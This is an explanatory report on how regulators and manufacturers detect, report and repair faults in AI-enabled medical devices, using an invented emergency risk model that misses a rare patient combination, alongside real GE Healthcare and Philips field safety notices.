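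ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey is small and measures what people believed, so it does not show how often AI outputs are wrong. Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes, which draft notes from conversations with patients, so many of the errors may not have involved risk scores. The 35% who were unsure are perhaps the most relevant here, because people cannot report errors they do not recognise.

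### Should surveillance be compulsory?

Writing for the Paragon Health Institute, a US health policy think tank, Coleman and Pencina want extra surveillance to be voluntary and limited to the devices that need it most. They argue that broad requirements would raise costs, slow adoption and favour wealthy health systems. The FDA can order surveillance only in specific circumstances and lacks the resources to expand it much. Its January 2025 draft guidance encourages manufacturers to submit monitoring plans but does not generally require them. Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers and hospitals to take part anyway, partly to reduce their legal liability.

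Their framework focuses on devices that could seriously harm patients and may give different outputs for identical inputs. The invented model does not fit this description, because it is locked and makes the same error every time. A locked model is not necessarily exempt, since the framework also includes a criterion for whether the training data represents the patients. However, this criterion is based on the patients' main demographic characteristics, and the invented model's training data could meet it.

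For models that keep learning after release, Coleman and Pencina propose repeating the manufacturer's original tests after one, three, six and twelve months, and then every year. Repeating the same tests on a locked model would only produce the same results.

In a later paper from the institute, *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Coleman (2026) points out that a device may fail for patients with unusual characteristics even when its training data represents their demographic groups well. He proposes a voluntary tool that would compare a patient's medical image with the device's training and test images. If the image was very different, the tool would warn the doctor before the device analysed it. The proposal covers only medical images. A similar tool for risk scores would probably give many unnecessary warnings, as other checks for unfamiliar patients do.

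Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that FDA already relies too much on finding problems after release, and that the rules for medical devices suit physical objects but work poorly for AI. Earlier surveillance programmes had incomplete and inaccurate data, and FDA warns against using its adverse event database to calculate how often events occur or to establish their cause. Kim sees some value in better-funded surveillance, but only as an addition to testing before release.

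Kim sets out three possible reforms. The FDA could keep treating medical AI as a device but require each new product to perform at least as well as the earlier device it claims to resemble, using recently collected data. It could instead regulate medical AI as a drug, or create a new centre for it.

The invented case supports Kim's concern about relying on surveillance, which can detect the fault only after the model has made errors on real patients. A written test case could expose it before release. But Kim's proposed comparison with an earlier device would probably miss the fault because it would include too few patients with the combination. Kim would also treat devices that use traditional linear models much like ordinary software, because reviewers can examine each weight separately. The invented additive model would probably fall into this category, but checking its weights one by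 one would not reveal the missing interaction.

Coleman and Pencina's registry would be better suited to finding the fault, but they acknowledge that it partly depends on wide adoption. They also want hospitals and manufacturers to review worrying trends before reporting them to FDA, to filter out problems specific to one hospital's patients or its use of the device. A failure caused by a rare combination could easily look like a local problem to the first hospital that notices it.

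Low participation would also delay discovery. If only five of the twenty hospitals joined, they would need nearly ten months to find 40 patients with the combination, instead of ten weeks. By then, about 72 patients with the combination across all twenty hospitals would have deteriorated without an alert, compared with about 18 if every hospital had joined.

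## How do manufacturers tell users, and how do they repair the model?

A manufacturer often has to report a suspected fault before it can prove that the fault exists. In the invented case, the manufacturer needs about ten weeks of pooled results from twenty hospitals to show that the model underestimates the risk for young patients with low blood pressure who take a beta-blocker, but the legal time limits for reporting can start when a doctor first complains.

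### When a manufacturer must report

Under *§ 803.50* of the US federal regulations (eCFR), a manufacturer must tell FDA when information from any source reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The manufacturer has to investigate each event, and FDA assumes the manufacturer knows anything it could learn by testing the device. A company that could rerun its model on the patient's data therefore has little excuse for omitting the result from its report.

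| Where | What the manufacturer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | 30 calendar days after learning of it |
| US | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days after learning that action is needed |
| US | Correction or removal to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days after starting it |
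| EU | Serious public health threat | 2 days after learning of it |
| EU | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days after learning of it |
| EU | Other serious incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| EU | Corrective action in the field | Before starting it, unless the action is urgent |

Under the eCFR's *§ 803.53*, a manufacturer has five working days to submit a report after learning that action is needed. It may learn this from trend analysis, so a pattern in pooled hospital data could start that period. The eCFR's *§ 806.10 Reports of corrections and removals* sets the 10-day deadline for reporting repairs. The report must describe the events behind the repair, any injuries, the number of devices and the letters to users. A manufacturer that lacks some of this information can explain why and say when it will supply the rest. The report does not count as an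 admission that the device harmed anyone. If a correction does not need a report, the manufacturer must still record why. A software update that improves the estimates for a small group might appear only in that internal record.

The EU deadlines come from the Medical Devices Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017). A manufacturer that is unsure whether it must report an incident has to report it anyway, but can send an incomplete report first. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group explains that whether an incident is serious depends on the harm it caused or could have caused (MDCG, 2023). A falsely low risk score could therefore be a serious incident even if a doctor ignored it and treated the patient in time.

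If the 24-year-old collapsed an hour after the model rated her low risk, the manufacturer would probably have ten days to report the collapse in the EU and 30 in the US. It would not have time to find 40 similar patients first.

The EU also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents above the frequency they expected for the device, if the increase could change the balance of benefit and risk. This rule would probably not reveal the invented fault, because the total number of missed cases has matched the expected number since release.

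A proposed revision of the EU regulation would extend the deadline for reporting some serious incidents from 15 to 30 days, according to *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing from the law firm Arthur Cox. The Council of the EU reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. Since June 2025, Great Britain's own regulations have set broadly the same deadlines for serious incidents as the current EU rules.

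### Recall classes and the content of a notice

FDA sorts recalls into three classes, defined in the eCFR's *Subpart A—General Provisions*. In a Class I recall, using the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. In Class II, using it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote. In Class III, using it is unlikely to cause harm.

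The recall class of the invented fault depends on whose risk FDA considers. For patients with the combination, prompt treatment would lower the risk of deterioration from 45% to 8%, so the missing alert could lead to avoidable deterioration in up to 74 of every 200 such patients. Those 200 patients occur among one million visits, and the probability of avoidable deterioration across all those visits is less than 1 in 10,000. FDA's rules for evaluating a hazard call for particular attention to the people at greatest risk, which would favour Class I.

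Under the eCFR's *§ 7.49 Recall communications*, a recall letter should be brief, identify the product, explain the reason for the recall and the hazard, and give specific instructions. It should contain no promotional material or irrelevant qualifications. The manufacturer should also make it easy for users to reply, and should follow up with those who don't. In the EU, the manufacturer must explain the malfunction and its risks clearly, "without understating the level of risk", and list every action users must take. It normally sends a draft to the national authority for comment, and the final notice becomes public.

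### Software outside the device rules, and the AI Act

None of these US duties applies to decision-support software that meets FDA's four conditions, because it is not a device. Its developer may still warn customers, perhaps because of a contract or the risk of a lawsuit. The invented alert is a device because staff must act on it at once. A developer could use similar data in a program that only suggests which patients to discuss at a weekly meeting and shows its reasons. If that program met the four conditions and had the same fault, the developer would not have to report it to FDA.

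In the EU, manufacturers will mainly follow the Medical Devices Regulation until 2028 when they report and correct a fault in a learned model. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. The newsletter reports that the European Parliament wanted to merge these requirements into the medical device rules, but the member states prevailed in keeping two parallel sets.

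### GE's five steps

GE Healthcare's CASE and CardioSoft systems record heart tracings during exercise or at rest. They can export a report as a PDF together with an XML file, which tells the hospital's record system where to find the PDF. In GE Healthcare's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021), the company listed five steps that could put one patient's report into another patient's record:

1. The system has automatic export turned on for both file types.
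2. Staff complete patient A's test.
3. They do not reboot the system.
4. They select patient B in the database and export that patient's XML file by hand.
5. The record system uses the file path in patient B's XML file to import the PDF.

The error puts one patient's report in another patient's record. GE Healthcare told hospitals that they could keep using automatic export but had to reboot before any manual export, which prevents the error. It also told them to check that the patient details in each PDF matched the record, which catches the error if somebody forgets to reboot. GE Healthcare knew of no injuries.

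The recall covered 11,295 devices, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Case Cardiac Assessment System* (2021). GE Healthcare sent its first letter on 19 April 2021 and offered a software patch, but could not patch systems running older versions of Windows. It first told hospitals not to connect those systems to a network. Three weeks later, a second letter told them to reboot before manual exports instead. The recall ended in January 2026.

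The triggers of other conventional faults are just as easy to list. For example, beudamed's *psur report* includes a recall of InteleShare, a medical image viewer whose length measurements could be wrong if a user reconstructed images in several planes and rotated them by hand. Users may recognise a trigger and still not notice the error. FDA reports that starting an application in GE HealthCare's AW Server could open the previous patient's exam with no warning.

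### Philips's scan settings

Magnetic resonance elastography measures liver stiffness, which helps doctors judge how badly the liver is scarred. Some Philips scanners do this with an algorithm from another company, Resoundant. Resoundant (2026) explained in a notice of 26 February that the algorithm estimates stiffness from a window with a fixed number of pixels. If the pixels are too small, the liver appears softer than it is. Resoundant recommends pixels of 1.65 mm and Philips had validated 1.5 mm, but the scanners defaulted to 1.17 or 1.25 mm, depending on the type of scan.

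Resoundant compared stiffness values from 390 exams. A significant number were low enough that doctors would probably have rated the patient's scarring a full stage too low. Resoundant was most concerned about patients with severe disease, who usually have no symptoms at this point.

Philips (2026) had received six complaints by March and knew of no injuries. It told hospitals to keep using the scanners but to set the width of the scanned area to 480 mm and the pixel size to 1.5 mm by hand. On some systems, users might have to enter the pixel size again because the software could change it to 1.48 mm. Philips expects to have a software upgrade by March 2027, subject to approval in each country. In January 2025, more than a year before the notice, Resoundant had given Philips a version of the algorithm that adjusts for pixel size, for use in a later release.

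Some notices would be more useful to a doctor than others. Philips put the direction of the error in the title of its letter, so a doctor can tell that patients with reassuring results need rechecking. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Philips MR 7700* (2026) mentions only "stiffness value errors". That entry covers 25 units of one scanner model and lists the cause as still under investigation by the company.

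The companies also differed on the look-back. Resoundant recommended reprocessing every exam done with the faulty settings and contacting patients whose results changed significantly. Philips did not include a look-back in its first letter, in April. In an update on 12 May, it left the decision to the doctors who had ordered the scans. These doctors can already request a new scan with the corrected settings, but hospitals cannot reprocess an old scan until they have the upgrade, which may take until March 2027.

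### Why a learned model's trigger is harder to state

Neither notice attributes the fault to a learned model. The Philips case resembles a learned-model fault more than the GE case does, because the error changes gradually with pixel size. Philips could give users a safe setting, so it did not have to identify the exact pixel size at which the values become unsafe. The maker of a risk model cannot do this, because the patient's data, not a setting, triggers the fault.

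The invented model receives low blood pressure as a yes-or-no input, based on a cut-off that somebody chose. The danger may begin slightly above that cut-off or only well below it. Suppose that among the 40 patients the manufacturer reviewed, 11 of the 20 with the lowest pressures deteriorated, compared with 7 of the other 20. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the manufacturer can't tell where the extra risk begins. It also has no evidence about patients who take another drug that slows the pulse, or whose only beta-blocker is in eye drops.

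Staff may not know which data the model received, either. A doctor can see the beta-blocker on the patient's chart while the model uses an older medication list, or learn of it from the patient when the record omits it. The fault in this case is a missing alert, so nothing on the screen prompts a check. Instructions therefore have to rely on facts that staff can establish at the bedside.

### A notice for the invented model

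The manufacturer could send the following notice once it has reviewed 40 patients. The notice is invented and omits the product codes and contact details that a real one would need.

> **Urgent field safety notice: falsely low risk scores in some patients under 30**
>
> The software can give a score that is much too low for patients under 30 who have low blood pressure and a normal pulse and who take a beta-blocker. A beta-blocker can keep the pulse normal during blood loss, so the software may not alert you even if the patient is bleeding heavily. In the records of 40 such patients, the software predicted 4 deteriorations, and 18 occurred. We do not yet know how low the blood pressure must be for this error to occur, or whether other drugs that slow the pulse also cause it. Until we correct the software, do not treat a low score or a missing alert as reassuring in these patients. Ask every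 patient under 30 with low blood pressure which medicines they take, since the record may be incomplete. If they take a beta-blocker or another drug that slows the pulse, have a senior clinician assess them promptly. Continue to act on alerts as usual. Within 30 days we will send you a list of past patients who may have received a wrong score. Please review their records, starting with patients you recently sent home, and contact anyone who needs further care. Confirm within seven days that you have received this notice.

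Asking patients with low blood pressure and a normal pulse about their medicines reaches more people than the fault affects. Twenty hospitals see about 30,000 such patients a year, or about four per hospital per day. The question takes little time and also helps identify patients whose beta-blocker is missing from the record.

Searching two years of the model's input data would find about 400 patients for the look-back. It would miss patients whose beta-blocker was missing from that data, so the hospitals should also search pharmacy records and later notes. A corrected result may still change treatment for liver disease, which develops slowly, but most bleeding patients will have recovered or died long before anyone reviews their records. The look-back can still help a patient who recently went home with an undetected problem, and it lets hospitals tell patients and families what happened.

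### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Patients with the combination | Other patients | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Safer if staff remember it | No change to their scores | Staff rarely meet such a patient |
| Blocked input range | Staff see that there is no estimate | No change if the block is narrow | Gives no help with the decision |
| Hand-written override | Software raises an alert | No change if the rule is narrow | Covers only the known combination |
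| Retraining | Estimate may become correct | Scores may change | Needs the most testing |
| Withdrawal | No false reassurance | Lose useful alerts | Removes the whole product |

A warning letter is the fastest option, but it depends on doctors remembering it, and each doctor in the hypothetical hospital sees a patient with the combination only about once every four years. If the letter led doctors to promptly treat half of the 200 patients who have the combination each year, and none of the rest, about 53 would deteriorate instead of 90.

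A message in the software appears when the right patient arrives. With a blocked input range, the software would tell staff that it cannot estimate the risk of a patient who has low blood pressure and takes a beta-blocker. An override would go further and alert them:

if low blood pressure and normal pulse and beta-blocker, then alert

Across twenty hospitals, this rule would add about 200 alerts a year, about 90 of them for patients who would deteriorate without prompt treatment, which is a good ratio for an alert. Engineers can test the rule easily because it doesn't change any other patient's score. But both the block and the override fail if the beta-blocker is missing from the data.

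The wrong override can introduce new errors. If the developers instead added 2 to the log-odds of every patient with low blood pressure and a beta-blocker, the 24-year-old's estimate would be correct. But the estimate for a patient whose pulse is fast despite the drug would rise from 45% to 86%. The 24-year-old's estimate would also become too high if a later version learned the interaction and nobody removed the override.

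The model correctly alerts staff to about 21,000 deteriorating patients a year at the twenty hospitals, so withdrawing the software would do more harm than good unless staff would notice nearly all of those patients without it. Withdrawal would make more sense if the manufacturer found many such faults and could not list them.

### What retraining does to other patients

Retraining sounds like the proper repair, but collecting more records and fitting the model again might change nothing. Two years at twenty hospitals provide two million visits, including 400 with the combination. The model predicts 40 deteriorations among those patients, and 180 occur. The rate at which the interaction term would reduce the average loss is therefore

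(180 − 40) / 2,000,000 = 0.00007

which is exactly the rate in the original 100,000 visits. A penalty of 0.0001 would still hold the term at zero. Developers with so much data would probably choose a weaker penalty, but they have to check that the term survives.

Manufacturers could instead count the rare patients much more heavily in training. If they keep the additive formula, the correction also affects other people. For example, the new fit might add 1 to each of the weights for low blood pressure and beta-blocker use.

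| Findings (pulse normal unless stated) | Old estimate | New estimate | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure and beta-blocker | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Low blood pressure | 7.6% | 18% | 7.6% |
| Beta-blocker | 2.4% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Fast pulse and beta-blocker | 15% | 33% | 15% |
| Low blood pressure and fast pulse | 38% | 62% | 38% |

The 24-year-old now gets the right estimate, but everyone else in the table gets a worse one. The estimate for patients who have a fast pulse and take a beta-blocker also crosses the 20% alert level, although their true risk is below it. The estimate for patients with only low blood pressure is now so close to 20% that one more minor finding could trigger an alert.

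Adding the interaction term avoids most of these side effects, provided the training records show the patients' real risk. After the notice, doctors will treat these patients promptly and only about 8% will deteriorate. A model fitted to those later records would learn that the combination is fairly safe, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. The developers should use records from before the notice, or count urgent treatment as an outcome too.

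To test the new version, developers can run both versions on the same past visits and list every patient whose alert status changes. They should look especially closely at patients who lose an alert. Overall accuracy could stay the same even if the new version misses 200 patients the old one detected, as long as it detects 200 others the old one missed. The developers should also repeat the subgroup tests, the four-way comparisons for all pairs of findings and the written test cases, and check the total number of alerts.

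To test the retrained model, manufacturers need patients with the combination whose data they did not use for retraining. If they keep 100 of the 400 for testing, about 45 of those will have deteriorated. Even if the new version alerts staff to all 45, it could still miss up to about 7% of patients with the combination who deteriorate.

### What change control plans allow

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If FDA has authorised the change in advance under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can release the update without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the update passes the plan's tests. The plan must describe the changes, the tests, and the benefits and risks.

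This could save months, but few manufacturers could use it for a fault like this one, because few AI-enabled devices have a plan. The plan must also cover the necessary change. Because nobody knew about the fault when they wrote the plan, it might allow developers only to refit the additive formula to new records, not to add an interaction term or an override.

The tests in a plan may also be too general. The Fibresolve update was tested against the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and a test like that would not show whether the invented fault was gone. Correcting all 180 misses over two years would raise overall sensitivity by only 0.3 percentage points, so a retrained model that corrected none of them could also pass. A manufacturer could improve the plan by requiring a minimum sensitivity, measured on a minimum number of patients, for any combination that surveillance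 identifies later.

A manufacturer with a plan must still report to FDA under the 10-day rule if it updates the model to reduce a risk to health.

### How early to warn users

Patients can die while a manufacturer waits for certainty. If the manufacturer waited for a full year of data instead of writing to users after ten weeks, another 160 patients with the combination would arrive at the twenty hospitals in the meantime. About 72 would deteriorate, compared with about 13 if all received prompt treatment.

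An early notice can be worthwhile even if the fault is probably not real. Suppose the manufacturer has only a few cases and thinks there is a 10% chance that they reflect a real fault. If everyone followed the notice, it would lead to 200 extra assessments a year. It would prevent 74 deteriorations if the fault were real, which at a 10% chance averages to about seven. That is one for every 27 assessments, which most emergency departments would probably accept.

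The argument is weaker when the manufacturer has many suspicions. If it sent a notice for each of the 22 or so false alarms that monthly tests of every pair can produce, staff would soon stop reading the notices. A warning that is too broad, such as "the software sometimes misses bleeding", might also lead doctors to ignore correct alerts without helping them know which patients to check.

Early notices may also need correction. GE Healthcare changed an instruction after three weeks, and Philips added its look-back, a review of old scans, after four. Anyone who had read only the first letter would have followed GE's outdated instruction or not known about Philips's review. Signed reply forms do not solve this, because they show that the hospital received a letter, not that the doctor on duty has read it.

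For the invented fault, the manufacturer should probably send the notice as soon as the evidence passes a threshold strict enough for 435 comparisons, or earlier if a clinician can explain the suspected danger. It should then add the override within weeks, so that staff no longer have to remember the notice, and retrain the model only when it has data from enough patients to test the new version.
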